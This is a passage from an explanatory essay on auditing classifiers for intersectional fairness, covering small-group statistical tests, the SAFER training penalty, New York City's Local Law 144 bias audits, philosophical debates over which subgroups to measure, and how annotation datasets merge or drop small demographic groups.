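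The middle of that range is less trustworthy. The standard interval is so narrow only because neither girl received a favourable prediction. With the flat prior, the girls' estimated rate is (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%, compared with about 20% for everyone else. Their group looks slightly favoured only because the prior adds two imaginary people, one with a favourable prediction.

A prior based on the training data is more realistic, but the analyst has to choose its strength. Ferrara and colleagues tried four strengths on the same group. The upper end of the interval was between 1 and 4 points above zero for the three weaker priors and exactly zero for the strongest, so the conclusion about these two girls could depend on a setting that nobody can check against data. With 210 people, the choice of prior made little difference.

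The difficulty grows with the number of attributes. Němeček and colleagues discuss a fairness measure by Foulds and colleagues that takes the ratio of outcome rates for every pair of groups and uses a Dirichlet prior to stabilize the estimates for small groups. They write that with many attributes, the prior's parameter determines the result. For example, if a classifier accepts the only member of one group and rejects the only member of another, a prior that adds one imaginary person per outcome to each group gives acceptance rates of 67% and 33%, a ratio of 2. Adding a tenth of a person instead gives 92% and 8%, a ratio of 11. The largest ratio among hundreds of such groups therefore depends mostly on the prior.

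### Bounds from single-attribute data

Error rates are much easier to estimate for large single-attribute groups, and they sometimes limit how high the error rate for an intersectional subgroup can be. Suppose a classifier wrongly rejects 5% of qualified Black applicants, half of whom are women. Even if all the wrongly rejected applicants were women, the error rate for qualified Black women would be at most 10%, however race and gender interact. But if women were only one in twenty of the qualified Black applicants, their error rate could be as high as 100%, so the bound is least useful for small subgroups, which need it most.

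According to Ferrara and colleagues, Mathieu Molina and Patrick Loiseau's *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) shows when fairness on single attributes is sufficient and derives bounds on intersectional unfairness that remain computable with many attributes.

The natural assumption for such a calculation is that race and gender are independent, both among all applicants and among those accepted. If the classifier accepts 50% of all applicants, 40% of Black applicants and 45% of women, then under this assumption it accepts 50% × (40/50) × (45/50) = 36% of Black women.

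In the previous section's job example, the classifier accepted only Black men and white women. The same calculation predicts that it accepted 50% of Black women, but it accepted none. The assumption failed because race and gender were unrelated among the applicants but perfectly related among those accepted. The single-attribute figures would be the same if the classifier were perfectly fair, so no bound calculated from them alone can rule out the worst case.

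Molina and Loiseau's general bounds do not require independence, but they hold only with high probability. Němeček and colleagues chose not to use the approach in their own audits because it does not identify a mistreated group by its attributes. A regulator might learn that most people belong to groups with small gaps without learning who the exceptions are.

### Tests that change with group size

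Ferrara and colleagues replace a fixed limit on the gap, such as 10 percentage points, with a statistical test that depends on how many people the auditor has observed. The test compares the acceptance rate in a group with the rate among everyone else:

1. Count the accepted and the rejected people inside the group and outside it, which gives four numbers.
2. If all four are at least 30, divide the gap by its standard error (the margin of error before multiplying by 1.96). This is a Wald test, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as a violation.
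3. If any of the four is below 30, use the flat Dirichlet prior to draw many plausible gaps. The result counts as a violation if the middle 95% of them excludes zero.

The cutoff of 30 is a common rule of thumb. On the Adult data, the procedure found 1,159 violations across all groups and twenty random splits with a cutoff of 1, and about 1,097 with any cutoff of 20 or more. The roughly 60 extra violations are probably mostly false alarms from using the Wald test on groups too small for it.

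The most useful result for anyone planning an audit is a calculation of how small is too small. It depends on how often the classifier rejects people in general:

| Share of the population rejected | Rejections needed to show that a group is disadvantaged |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 |
| 40% | 8 of 10 |
| 50% | 9 of 10 |
| 90% | 35 of 35 |

The last row matters for hiring, where rejection is the usual outcome. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a fair tool would still reject all 35 members of a group 2.5% of the time. An auditor with 34 trans South Asian applicants, all of whom the tool rejected, could not show a violation with this test. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range of group sizes where this happens a "no-power zone".

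The test gave more consistent results than a fixed limit of 10 points. For one small COMPAS group, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of the twenty splits, and the test never did. For a large group in the Adult data, the test detected a gap that was below the fixed limit. Consistency in small groups is not very impressive, though, because a test that can hardly ever detect a violation will give the same result on nearly every split. Ferrara and colleagues also report that no single limit on the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues separates true violations from the rest, but they use their own test to decide which violations are true.

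The test assumes that the people in the data are an independent random sample from the population of interest. Finding no violation is evidence of equal treatment only if the group was large enough for the test to detect one. In very large groups, the test can flag gaps too small to matter. The procedure also tests each group at the same 5% level, so an auditor who applies it to 180 groups needs a separate correction for the accumulated false alarms.

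### Training on gaps that the data support

Similar reasoning can guide the training of a classifier. Developers often add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimizes, which trades some accuracy for smaller gaps between groups. An ordinary penalty treats a 15-point gap in a group of five the same as one in a group of 5,000. The classifier may then learn to correct chance gaps in the training data, which makes its predictions worse without making it fairer to new people.

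*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), published in November, proposes a method called SAFER that penalizes only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. Leaving out some smoothing, the penalty for each group is

max(0, |gap| − 1.96 × standard error)

If the gap is 15 points and the standard error is 5, the penalty applies to 15 − (1.96 × 5) = 5.2 points. If the standard error is 8, the penalty is zero. The gap concerns equal opportunity, which means people who should get a favourable result have the same chance of getting it whatever their group. Only those people count towards a group's size.

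The training algorithm treats the subtracted amount as fixed within each update, because it could otherwise lower the penalty by making the standard error larger. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero in tiny groups where everyone gets the same result, so the method instead uses a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better two separate rates fit the data than one shared rate. In a comparison that kept the usual formula, 2.7% of the groups, all tiny, accounted for 99% of the penalty. SAFER also applies a small penalty to every group, because training can otherwise stall when gaps get close to the cutoff.

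On each of five datasets, the researchers looked for the most accurate version of each method that at least halved the average gap beyond what chance explains. The table gives log loss, a measure of prediction error. Lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.693. The ungated penalty squares each gap regardless of its reliability.

| Dataset | Average people per group who should get a favourable result | SAFER | Ungated penalty |
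|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| German Credit | 11 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 12 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 35 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| ACS Coverage (health insurance) | 104 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER was better every time, but by a worthwhile margin only on the Adult data, which had the smallest groups. Removing the gate made no difference on COMPAS, and mattered on Adult only when the fairness penalty was strong. Much of the advantage on Adult came from a separate change. SAFER measures gaps in something close to the program's final yes-or-no decisions, while the ungated penalty uses raw probabilities.

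The gate mattered most on German Credit, where the unpenalized classifier had almost no gaps that the data could confirm. With the gate, the classifier stayed about as accurate as it was without any fairness penalty. Without the gate, a strong penalty raised the log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is as bad as guessing. This is good evidence that the gate prevents needless damage. It is harder to tell from these scores whether the gate makes small groups better off, because the experiments' measure of unfairness counts a gap as zero when the data can't confirm it.

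In a simulation, researchers gave people who deserved a favourable result an 85% chance of getting one if they were in a large group and a 70% chance if they were in one of several smaller groups, a gap of 15 percentage points. In groups with about five deserving people, the data confirmed the gap only 9% of the time, barely more often than they falsely confirmed one in groups that had none (7%). The figure rose to 52% with 30 deserving people and 95% with 120. A check that requires a confirmed gap will therefore usually miss problems in the smallest groups, however badly the classifier treats them.

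The smallest groups nevertheless did fairly well with SAFER in the simulation. It narrowed their average gap by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new people, while the ungated penalty, at a similar overall accuracy, narrowed it by 9.0 and 3.7 points. All the disadvantaged groups had the same kind of gap, so a correction learned from the larger ones probably suited the small ones too. A small group with a different kind of gap would not benefit in this way, and SAFER would fail it much as partial pooling would.

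*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that the method can leave a real disparity in a small group uncorrected, and recommends treating such groups as unresolved. Auditors can collect more data, combine related groups, or look at other evidence, such as which information the program uses and how it reaches its decisions. In Moore's case against Hughes Helicopter, where two promotions would have closed the statistical gap, that kind of evidence would have been more informative than a ratio.

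### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an intersectional audit of automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion, and its rules show how a regulator deals with small groups. Employers may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and they must publish the results.

*The Rules of the City of New York* require the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each of seven race or ethnicity categories, and each combination of the two. Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* explains that the impact ratio is a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores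 above the median. The required combinations don't include age or any other attribute, and the section on audits requires neither a minimum ratio nor a margin of error.

An auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then include a justification for the exclusion, along with the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection added this permission after public comments on an earlier draft, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023).

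The rule's own example, with 2,571 applicants in fourteen combined categories, shows the effect of this permission. Native American or Alaska Native women have the lowest impact ratio, 0.789, just below the four-fifths warning level. The tool selected seven of the 17 women in this category. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90, and the margin of error on their selection rate is about ±23 percentage points. Since these women make up 0.7% of the applicants, the auditor could omit their impact ratio, along with those for Native American or Alaska Native men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. The lowest published ratio would then be 0.806, for Black men, which is above the warning level. Readers could still calculate the omitted ratios from the selection rates that the auditor has to publish.

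(The example also contains a slip. It gives a selection rate of 50% for Hispanic applicants overall, but 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women.)

A 2% cutoff is a poor guide to reliability, because the margin of error depends on the number of people in a category and barely on their share of the total. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the data, which is too much to exclude. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives them an impact ratio of 1.00. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a category of 1,900 people, even though the margin of error for their selection rate would be only about ±2 points. A minimum count or a maximum margin of error for every category would have worked better.

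Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 was weak in the law's first years. The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how DCWP handled complaints and checked compliance. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCWP had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post a bias audit, according to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), so an employer could avoid scrutiny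 by publishing nothing.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations and has since gained more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (November 2026). The law firm describes more aggressive enforcement under Sam Levine, who became commissioner about ten months before publication. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas under scrutiny and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

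## Which combinations of attributes should be measured

New York's rules tell auditors to cross sex with race or ethnicity and then stop. A hiring tool could treat disabled Black women badly without any of the required figures showing it. Adding disability would help, but someone could then ask about disabled Black women over 50, or those who are immigrants. The difficulty takes the form of an argument:

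1. Unfair treatment of a combined group matters even if a classifier treats every single-attribute group fairly.
2. Adding an attribute splits the existing groups into smaller ones.
3. Nobody can measure an error rate for a group that is small enough.
4. Every audit therefore leaves out some groups that matter, and somebody has to choose which.

In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), the philosopher Youjin Kong argues that no choice of groups is satisfactory. According to Kong, auditors who want parity (equal rates) among all possible groups must keep splitting them until only individuals are left. Auditors who stop sooner can always be accused of picking their groups arbitrarily, which was the original complaint about fairness gerrymandering.

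### Does the argument hold?

It is hard to deny that unfairness to combined groups matters, since a Black woman rejected by a classifier gains nothing when it accepts Black men and white women. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) finds no sufficient moral justification for checking only one attribute at a time.

Not every combination matters equally. Kong imagines a company where Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees have done well, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees have not. A hiring algorithm trained on the company's records would learn to prefer the visa holders. Kong asks whether the citizens need protection or whether the pattern is a coincidence. If it is a coincidence, the algorithm still misjudges good applicants, but they can expect to do better at other employers. People who face discrimination are likely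 to face it again elsewhere, which is a good reason to check their treatment first.

Each added attribute can split groups further, but the number of people limits how far this can go. Thirty-three yes-or-no attributes define about 8.6 billion combinations, more than there are people. Many splits also make no difference to how a classifier treats people. If it treats left-handed and right-handed Black women alike, an auditor loses nothing by counting them together.

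In principle, an auditor could avoid choosing between combinations of attributes by measuring only the finest groups. *Intersectional Fairness* (Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama, 2023) proves that if a classifier is fair across the finest groups, it is also fair across broader ones. For example, the acceptance rate for Black women is a weighted average of the rates for younger and older Black women, so it lies between them. If every finest group has an acceptance rate between 45% and 55%, so does every broader group. The same reasoning works for error rates. But fairness across broad groups doesn't guarantee fairness across the finer groups within them, as the job example showed.

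Measuring every combination of attributes is impractical because some groups would be too small. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues give a European example with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which produce 2,592 groups even without age. Some groups may contain only one person, and a classifier's accuracy for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%.

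So audits that report error rates have to choose which combinations of attributes to measure. An investigator can also learn about a group in other ways, such as interviewing four people or reading their files. Gasdaglis and Madva, in *Intersectionality as a Regulative Ideal*, accept that intersectionality leads to endless subdivision if it is a thesis about what groups or oppression are. They propose treating it as an ideal that guides inquiry. On that view, an investigator should stay ready to ask whether a further division matters, but doesn't need to have made every possible division.

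Kong's argument also doesn't fully support the charge of arbitrariness. A stopping point isn't arbitrary if there is a good reason for it, even if a slightly different point would have been just as good.

### Every group that is large enough

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) sets the most demanding standard, requiring outcomes to be about equally likely for every combination of the protected attributes. According to *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023), this approach disregards no subgroup but suffers from sparse data.

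The usual compromise is to measure only groups above a minimum size. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) sets such a threshold and also monitors single-attribute groups, which is a sensible precaution. Suppose the threshold is 50 people, and a test includes 400 women spread evenly over ten ethnicities. Each combined group has 40 members, so an auditor who measured only combined groups above the threshold would leave out all 400 women.

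Kong objects to size thresholds because a group may be small in the data as a result of the oppression it suffers, and its size has nothing to do with whether it deserves protection. At General Motors' St. Louis plant, for example, any size threshold applied to the workforce before 1970 would have excluded Black women, because GM had hired only one. Kong is right about protection, but a threshold can also simply mark the limits of what the data can show. It does harm when an auditor reports that unmeasured groups passed.

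Himmelreich and colleagues object that the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues violates "minimal justice", their requirement that the standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. They add that the measure discourages companies from collecting data. Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for a minority that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes a limit of 0.01. If the company collects more data, so that the minority makes up 20%, the gap becomes 0.14 (misprinted in the paper as 0.014) and the same classifier fails. Kearns and colleagues have a partial answer, because they define the weight as a share of the population. An auditor who deliberately recruits extra members of a minority can still weight the gap by the minority's population share, but the standard remains lower for small groups.

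Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether a classifier works well enough for everyone, rather than whether it works equally well for everyone. They calculate a range for each group's accuracy using the usual margin-of-error formula, with a multiplier of 1.64 instead of 1.96.

The "optimist" presumes that the classifier is good enough until the data show otherwise, and reports the lowest upper end among the groups. The "pessimist" demands proof and reports the lowest lower end. Suppose a classifier is right 80% of the time in each of two groups:

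| People tested | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 67% | 93% |
| 400 | 77% | 83% |

The optimist's score is 83% and depends entirely on the large group. The pessimist's score is 67% because of the small group, and the company can raise it by testing more people from that group. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge that the optimist's version can reward a company for not collecting data on small groups. But in their experiments on benchmark datasets, both scores tended to rise as they added data on the group that was keeping the score low.

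A minimum accuracy standard suits a toxicity filter better than a hiring tool. If the filter is accurate enough for everyone, slightly higher accuracy for some groups may not matter much. Job applicants compete with each other, so one group can still lose jobs if a hiring tool is 90% accurate for them and 99% accurate for another group.

The proposal also doesn't settle which groups to measure. The two scores cover "all relevant groups", and Himmelreich and colleagues leave others to decide which those are. The pessimist can't include every group, because very small groups provide too little evidence. Even three correct decisions out of three establish only that accuracy is at least about 37%, using an exact calculation. With 2,592 groups, hardly any classifier could pass.

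### Groups with a history of disadvantage

Auditors can use history to decide which small groups to examine. Black women's history distinguishes them from the West Coast graduates in Kong's example, and history also helps explain why a group is missing from the data. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, a review by Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, recommends statistical methods that preserve the social and historical characteristics of combined groups. They criticize a paper for excluding "semantically meaningless" subgroups without explaining what would make a subgroup meaningful.

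The simplest option is to measure the attributes that discrimination law protects. Kong argues that this might stop the endless subdivision of groups, but would leave out people the law does not yet protect. Sexual orientation and gender identity, for example, are fairly recent additions to US anti-discrimination law. A court can also recognize two attributes separately but refuse to consider them in combination, as the trial judge did in *DeGraffenreid*.

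A list of subgroups based on past discrimination can also miss new patterns, such as the poor results for Black men in the résumé audits. History is more useful for choosing which subgroups need extra data than for ruling any out.

### What practitioners told researchers

Companies often choose which combinations to measure based on what data are available. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organizations who worked on algorithmic fairness or knew the relevant rules on demographic data. Most (34) came from for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the US. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists, LinkedIn and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems arise than of how common they are.

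Almost all the companies that collected their own data had data on gender and age. Few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had direct access to data on race, so most did not try to check for racial bias, let alone for bias against Black women. One manager said gender got priority "because we can do something about that".

Many practitioners were unhappy with the standard categories. A product manager in hiring said the official categories, with six boxes for race and two for gender, dated from the 1960s and did not work for a lot of people. But they didn't know how many options to add. A researcher expanding one organization's categories said a list could have 20 or even 100 options, and wondered what a reasonable limit would be.

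One healthcare leader's argument for keeping categories coarse was that a patient with rare answers can become "an N of 1" whom nobody knows how to help, and might do better if the provider grouped them with other patients. As with partial pooling, grouping fails if the patient differs from the others in a way that matters.

Combining attributes made the choice even harder, because five attributes with four options each give 1,024 groups, too many for a small team to work through. Another manager said almost nobody feels they have the authority to say which groups matter. When practitioners did choose, policy teams sometimes asked why they were testing for something no policy mentioned. A substantial minority of participants had shelved work on categories they considered important.

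### Groups that affected people name

Some of the teams had used written feedback from clients and users to find groups for whom their product worked badly. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, would give the people concerned more power. They favour data cooperatives, whose members pool their data for mutual benefit, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data. Members could influence which categories an audit uses, which tests it runs and what counts as fair. Indigenous data projects offer a precedent. Tribes that led their own data collection rejected "blood quantum", an outside standard that defines membership by ancestry.

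This answers the manager's worry about authority, and it gives auditors a reason to stop subdividing groups when the people in them see no need to. But it depends on people knowing that something is wrong. A user can see that a camera fails to detect her face, but a rejected applicant can't see how a hiring tool scored everyone else. Small or scattered groups may also have no organization to speak for them. Andrus and Villeneuve also acknowledge that poorer people may be more likely to give up their privacy for payment, and that companies have little reason to take part unless someone compels them.

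An auditor can search the large groups, collect extra data on groups with a known history of discrimination, and add groups that users nominate. Each approach is likely to find cases that the others miss. If the auditor also publishes a list of the groups left out, with reasons, outsiders can challenge the choice.

### Is parity the wrong goal?

Kong doubts that a better list of groups would be enough. Kong argues that researchers who compile such lists study intersecting attributes, such as race and gender, whereas intersectionality is about intersecting systems of oppression, such as racism and sexism. Equal rates across groups can leave those systems intact. Suppose a philosophy graduate programme admits a third of each group of applicants, taking ten of 30 white men and one of three Black women. Kong argues that this reproduces the shortage of Black women in philosophy, and that admitting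 two or all three of the women could be fairer.

Parity also requires the system to recognize a group. Kong cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans writer who describes airport body scanners that make the operator choose "male" or "female". Either choice leads to a false alarm for Costanza-Chock. Nobody can use the scanner's data to compare false alarm rates between nonbinary and other travellers, because the data has no nonbinary category.

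Ovalle and colleagues looked for the same narrow focus in 30 papers from AI venues, which they found by searching Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning". They wrote three or four questions on each of six themes and counted a paper as engaging with a theme if it answered at least one. By this lenient test, 97% of the papers engaged with complexity, which in AI fairness often means covering many groups, and 53% engaged with power. The share that engaged with relationality, meaning how social structures and categories affect one another, fell from 60% to 7% when a paper had to answer three questions. Of the papers that cited the literature on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of those that didn't, but only eight papers didn't cite it, so the difference could be due to chance.

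Neither Kong nor Ovalle and colleagues conclude that counting subgroups is a mistake. Kong calls parity among subgroups a step forward, and Ovalle and colleagues "do not reject subgroup fairness outright". Kong's admissions example relies on a subgroup count, a 2016 estimate that only about 40 Black women had ever earned a philosophy PhD in the US.

Their criticism is most useful for the question of what the classifier is for, which comes before the choice of groups. Ovalle and colleagues object to papers that test fairness methods on predictions of reoffending, because they think such predictions support unjust policing and imprisonment however equal the error rates are. Kong suggests redesigning these tools to guide rehabilitation. An audit of all 2,592 groups would not address either point, even if it found perfect parity.

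### Fixed categories and unmeasured harm

Andrus and Villeneuve warn that demographic data can make social groups look like natural kinds, which are categories, such as gold, whose members have something in common whether or not anybody classifies them. For example, if Black defendants have more arrests on record, an analyst may conclude that they are more prone to crime, when the cause is discriminatory policing. Andrus and Villeneuve call this studying race instead of racism. Fixed categories also fit some people poorly because identities can change over time or between settings, as they often do for queer and multiracial people.

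A separate article by Kong (2022) in the journal *Ergo* connects this objection to the problem of endless subdivision, which begins when people treat "Black" as one unified identity. When that fails, they look for a smaller one, such as "Black women", which they can divide in turn. An auditor doesn't need a unified identity at any level. An error rate for Black women measures how a classifier performs on them on average, and it can be accurate and useful even if they have little else in common.

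The main reply to the objection is that harm is harder to contest when nobody has measured it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for racial data on everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities often left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, these omissions largely hid the particular vulnerability of Black, Indigenous and Latinx people until data collection and estimation improved. Costanza-Chock described the scanner's failure without any statistics, but one traveller's account can't establish how often it happens or to whom.

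Auditors can avoid some problems by choosing categories according to how the harm occurs. If a website's users turn people away for looking Black, the relevant attribute is perceived race, and auditors who rely on self-reported race may miss the discrimination. Recording perceived race makes no claim about anyone's nature, but a person or program has to guess it, and several practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues expected a backlash if their companies tried this.

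## How questionnaires and data cleaning remove subgroups

An auditor may find nobody in the data with the combination of attributes they chose to examine. For example, a nonbinary annotator with a Lebanese father and a Black mother must pick "man" or "woman" or drop out if the form offers only those two options. If the form allows only one answer about ethnicity, it omits one parent's. When cleaning the data, researchers may also merge everyone who chose "Middle Eastern" into "Other" and leave nonbinary people out of the analysis because there are so few.

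Others can undo the merging and dropping of subgroups if the published dataset keeps people's original answers, but they cannot recover answers that the questionnaire did not allow.

### Missing options and single answers

The raters in DIVE, the dataset of image safety ratings from *Whose View of Safety?*, are all men or women and come from only five ethnic groups: White, Black, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian. Its creators crossed these categories with three age bands to get 30 combinations, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. They acknowledge in a footnote that using two genders is a simplification, and explain that they needed equal numbers in every combination and had to recruit through Prolific, a website for paid study participants.

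That requirement makes the exclusion hard to avoid. A third gender would have added 15 combinations and at least 345 people, including 23 nonbinary South Asians aged 44 or over. But equal numbers matter mainly for comparing the combinations with each other. The team could have added a single group of 23 nonbinary raters of any age and ethnicity, for about $520 at the $22.50 it paid each participant. That group would have been no use for studying nonbinary Black raters, but it could have shown whether nonbinary raters as a whole gave very different ratings from everyone else.

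The five ethnic groups also leave out Indigenous, Middle Eastern and multiracial people, and a Filipino rater belongs to neither of the Asian ones.

Sometimes an answer option applies to so many respondents that it hides the subgroups among them. Homan and colleagues recruited raters in the US and India and asked them about their race or ethnicity. In India, nearly everyone could truthfully answer "South Asian". The survey had no question about caste or religion, so the data can't show whether Dalit raters, whose castes other Hindus traditionally treated as untouchable, judged the conversations differently from upper-caste raters. American categories don't capture this distinction, which could well matter for judging abuse in India.

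Subgroups are also lost when people can give only one answer. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of three communities (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women) to label posts containing reclaimed slurs, which some members use among themselves with pride or affection. The team recognized that one person could belong to several of these communities, so it let annotators choose which slur to label. A queer Black woman could therefore label posts for whichever community she chose, but the comparison between slurs doesn't treat queer Black women as a separate group. The team also asked detailed questions about race, pronouns and sexuality beforehand, but with six to nine annotators per slur, it could hardly have combined the answers to compare subgroups.

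Homan and colleagues put 11 raters in a "multiracial" category. Such a category lets people avoid choosing a single race, but it also hides which one they would have picked, so a rater with Black and White parents ends up in the same group as one with Asian and Latino parents.

### Merged answers

Ten of Homan and colleagues' raters identified as Indigenous, a category that includes Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Indigenous Mexicans. The researchers acknowledge that grouping these peoples together probably hides differences in language, culture and experience. They used a single category to protect the raters' privacy and to make sure that Indigenous views appeared in the results. The second reason is a good one, because researchers often delete such small groups, as Prabhakaran and colleagues did.

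Their "Other" category is harder to defend. It combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, whom the team moved there "to preserve anonymity", two who preferred not to give their ethnicity, and one who had chosen "Other". In the main model of the full dataset, these seven had 2.6 times White raters' odds of giving a less safe rating, other attributes being equal, the highest ratio for any ethnic group.

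Homan and colleagues call the difference robust, but the 95% interval runs from 0.89 to 8.28, which is consistent with no difference. In a simpler model without interactions, the estimate fell to 1.7, below those for South Asian and Indigenous raters. Even if the difference is real, it might come from the four Middle Eastern or North African raters or from the two who didn't give their ethnicity, so a company that wanted to hear more from people like these wouldn't know whom to recruit.

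In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) merged demographic categories on a larger scale. They showed 1,000 online workers pairs of similar comments about different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other. For most of the analysis, they reduced race to White and Non-White, age to under 38 and 38 or over, and education to two levels, to have "enough samples" for robust results.

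Merging groups gives a more precise average, but opposite views can cancel out, as opposite decisions did in the job example. If the Non-White group were half Black and half Asian, and 60% of the Black annotators and 40% of the Asian annotators called a deletion unfair, the group's rate would be 50%, which could match the White rate. This could happen in practice, since Homan and colleagues found East Asian and South Asian raters on opposite sides of White raters. Lerner and colleagues found no significant difference between White and Non-White annotators' own opinions, but that result is little evidence about any particular ethnic group.

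### Groups dropped before the analysis

Lerner and colleagues also had 12 nonbinary participants, but excluded them from every analysis involving gender because there were so few, which they list as a limitation. Their main regression included gender alongside all the other attributes, so these 12 people were presumably missing from the estimates for race, age and LGBTQ+ identity too. Many of them were probably LGBTQ+, so the LGBTQ+ estimate likely left out some LGBTQ+ participants.

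The team was less cautious in a later part of the paper, which pooled the new data with an older dataset. There it reported accuracy scores for 24 combinations of gender, race, age and party, including one group of five people (older Non-White Republican women) and another of seven. Twelve nonbinary participants were enough for a very rough estimate of their answers, and publishing it with a wide margin of error would have been better than leaving them out.

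Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, used a hate speech dataset that distinguishes seven racial groups. They kept four (Asian, Black, Latinx and White) and omitted Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander people. Their model predicts how annotators from each group judge posts about each group, so it needs labels for every pair of annotator group and target group. Seven groups make 49 pairs, and four make 16. They explain the omission by saying that pairs were "extremely sparse". Even among the groups they kept, only 551 of 50,729 labels (1.1%) came from Latinx annotators judging posts about Asian people, while White annotators supplied 76%.

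A group of annotators can be large enough to study on its own but too small to pair with each group the posts discuss. Middle Eastern annotators might have given enough labels for an estimate across all posts, even if very few of them had judged posts about Pacific Islanders. Gupta and colleagues designed their model to handle sparse pairs by sharing information between groups, so the three omitted groups would have been its most informative test. The dataset is public and records all seven groups, so someone else could still run that test.

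Categories made by merging groups are often dropped later. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) analyses hospital decisions by race and leaves out "Native American" because the category was too small and "Other" because it was not specific enough. Both reasons are understandable, but once a patient's answer has been merged into "Other", it is of little use to later researchers.

Quality control can also remove people. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They flagged raters who gave the same answer repeatedly, took an unusually short or long time, or disagreed with other raters abnormally often, then inspected each flagged rater's answers by hand. Flagging disagreement makes sense if most of it comes from carelessness, but a rater from a small group with an unusual view of harm will also disagree with most of the others. The manual check should have caught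 some of these cases, though it relied on a person's judgment of what looks suspicious. The paper's description of the procedure gives no demographics for the 31, so readers can't tell whether it removed some groups more than others.

Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer, are safer because they don't penalize opinions. DIVE's main results exclude the raters who failed these checks, but the published dataset includes them and shows which raters failed.

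### How a small group identifies a person

Protecting raters' anonymity is a serious reason for merging categories. Homan and colleagues' table of raters has four gender categories, eight ethnic categories, three age bands and three levels of education. That makes 288 possible combinations for 252 people, before counting country or sexual orientation, so many raters must have been the only person with their combination.

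Suppose a company publishes a file with one row per rater and no names. A colleague who knows that one of the raters is a Moroccan man in his fifties who didn't go to college can identify him if only one row matches. The colleague can then read everything else in the row, including his sexual orientation and how he judged every conversation about religion or sex. The risk is greater when the raters work for the same firm, as Homan and colleagues' paid contractors may have done, than when they are strangers on a crowdwork website.

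Merging him into a seven-person "Other" protects him only a little. Two genders and three age bands make six combinations, so each combination contains about one of the seven people on average. To protect him properly, the company would have to merge or remove several columns.

Leaving a small group out of a table doesn't always keep its members' answers private. If a table shows that 60 of 100 raters called a conversation unsafe, including 31 of the 50 women and 28 of the 49 men, readers can work out that the one remaining rater also called it unsafe. To prevent this, the publisher has to withhold a second figure or round them all.

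Of the four annotation teams that merged or omitted groups, only Homan and colleagues cited anonymity. Privacy is a better reason to limit what researchers publish than what they analyse. A team that holds the full answers can study a small group privately, publish the group's average if that identifies nobody, and put only merged categories in the public file. It can also let approved researchers see the details under a confidentiality agreement. These steps would not have made an estimate from four Middle Eastern or North African raters reliable, but they would help with a group of 40.

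### Hospital risk scores and finer racial categories

Merging people into a coarse category would lose little information if they were much alike. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, using 418,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients there could describe themselves broadly, such as "Asian", or more specifically, such as "Asian – Chinese".

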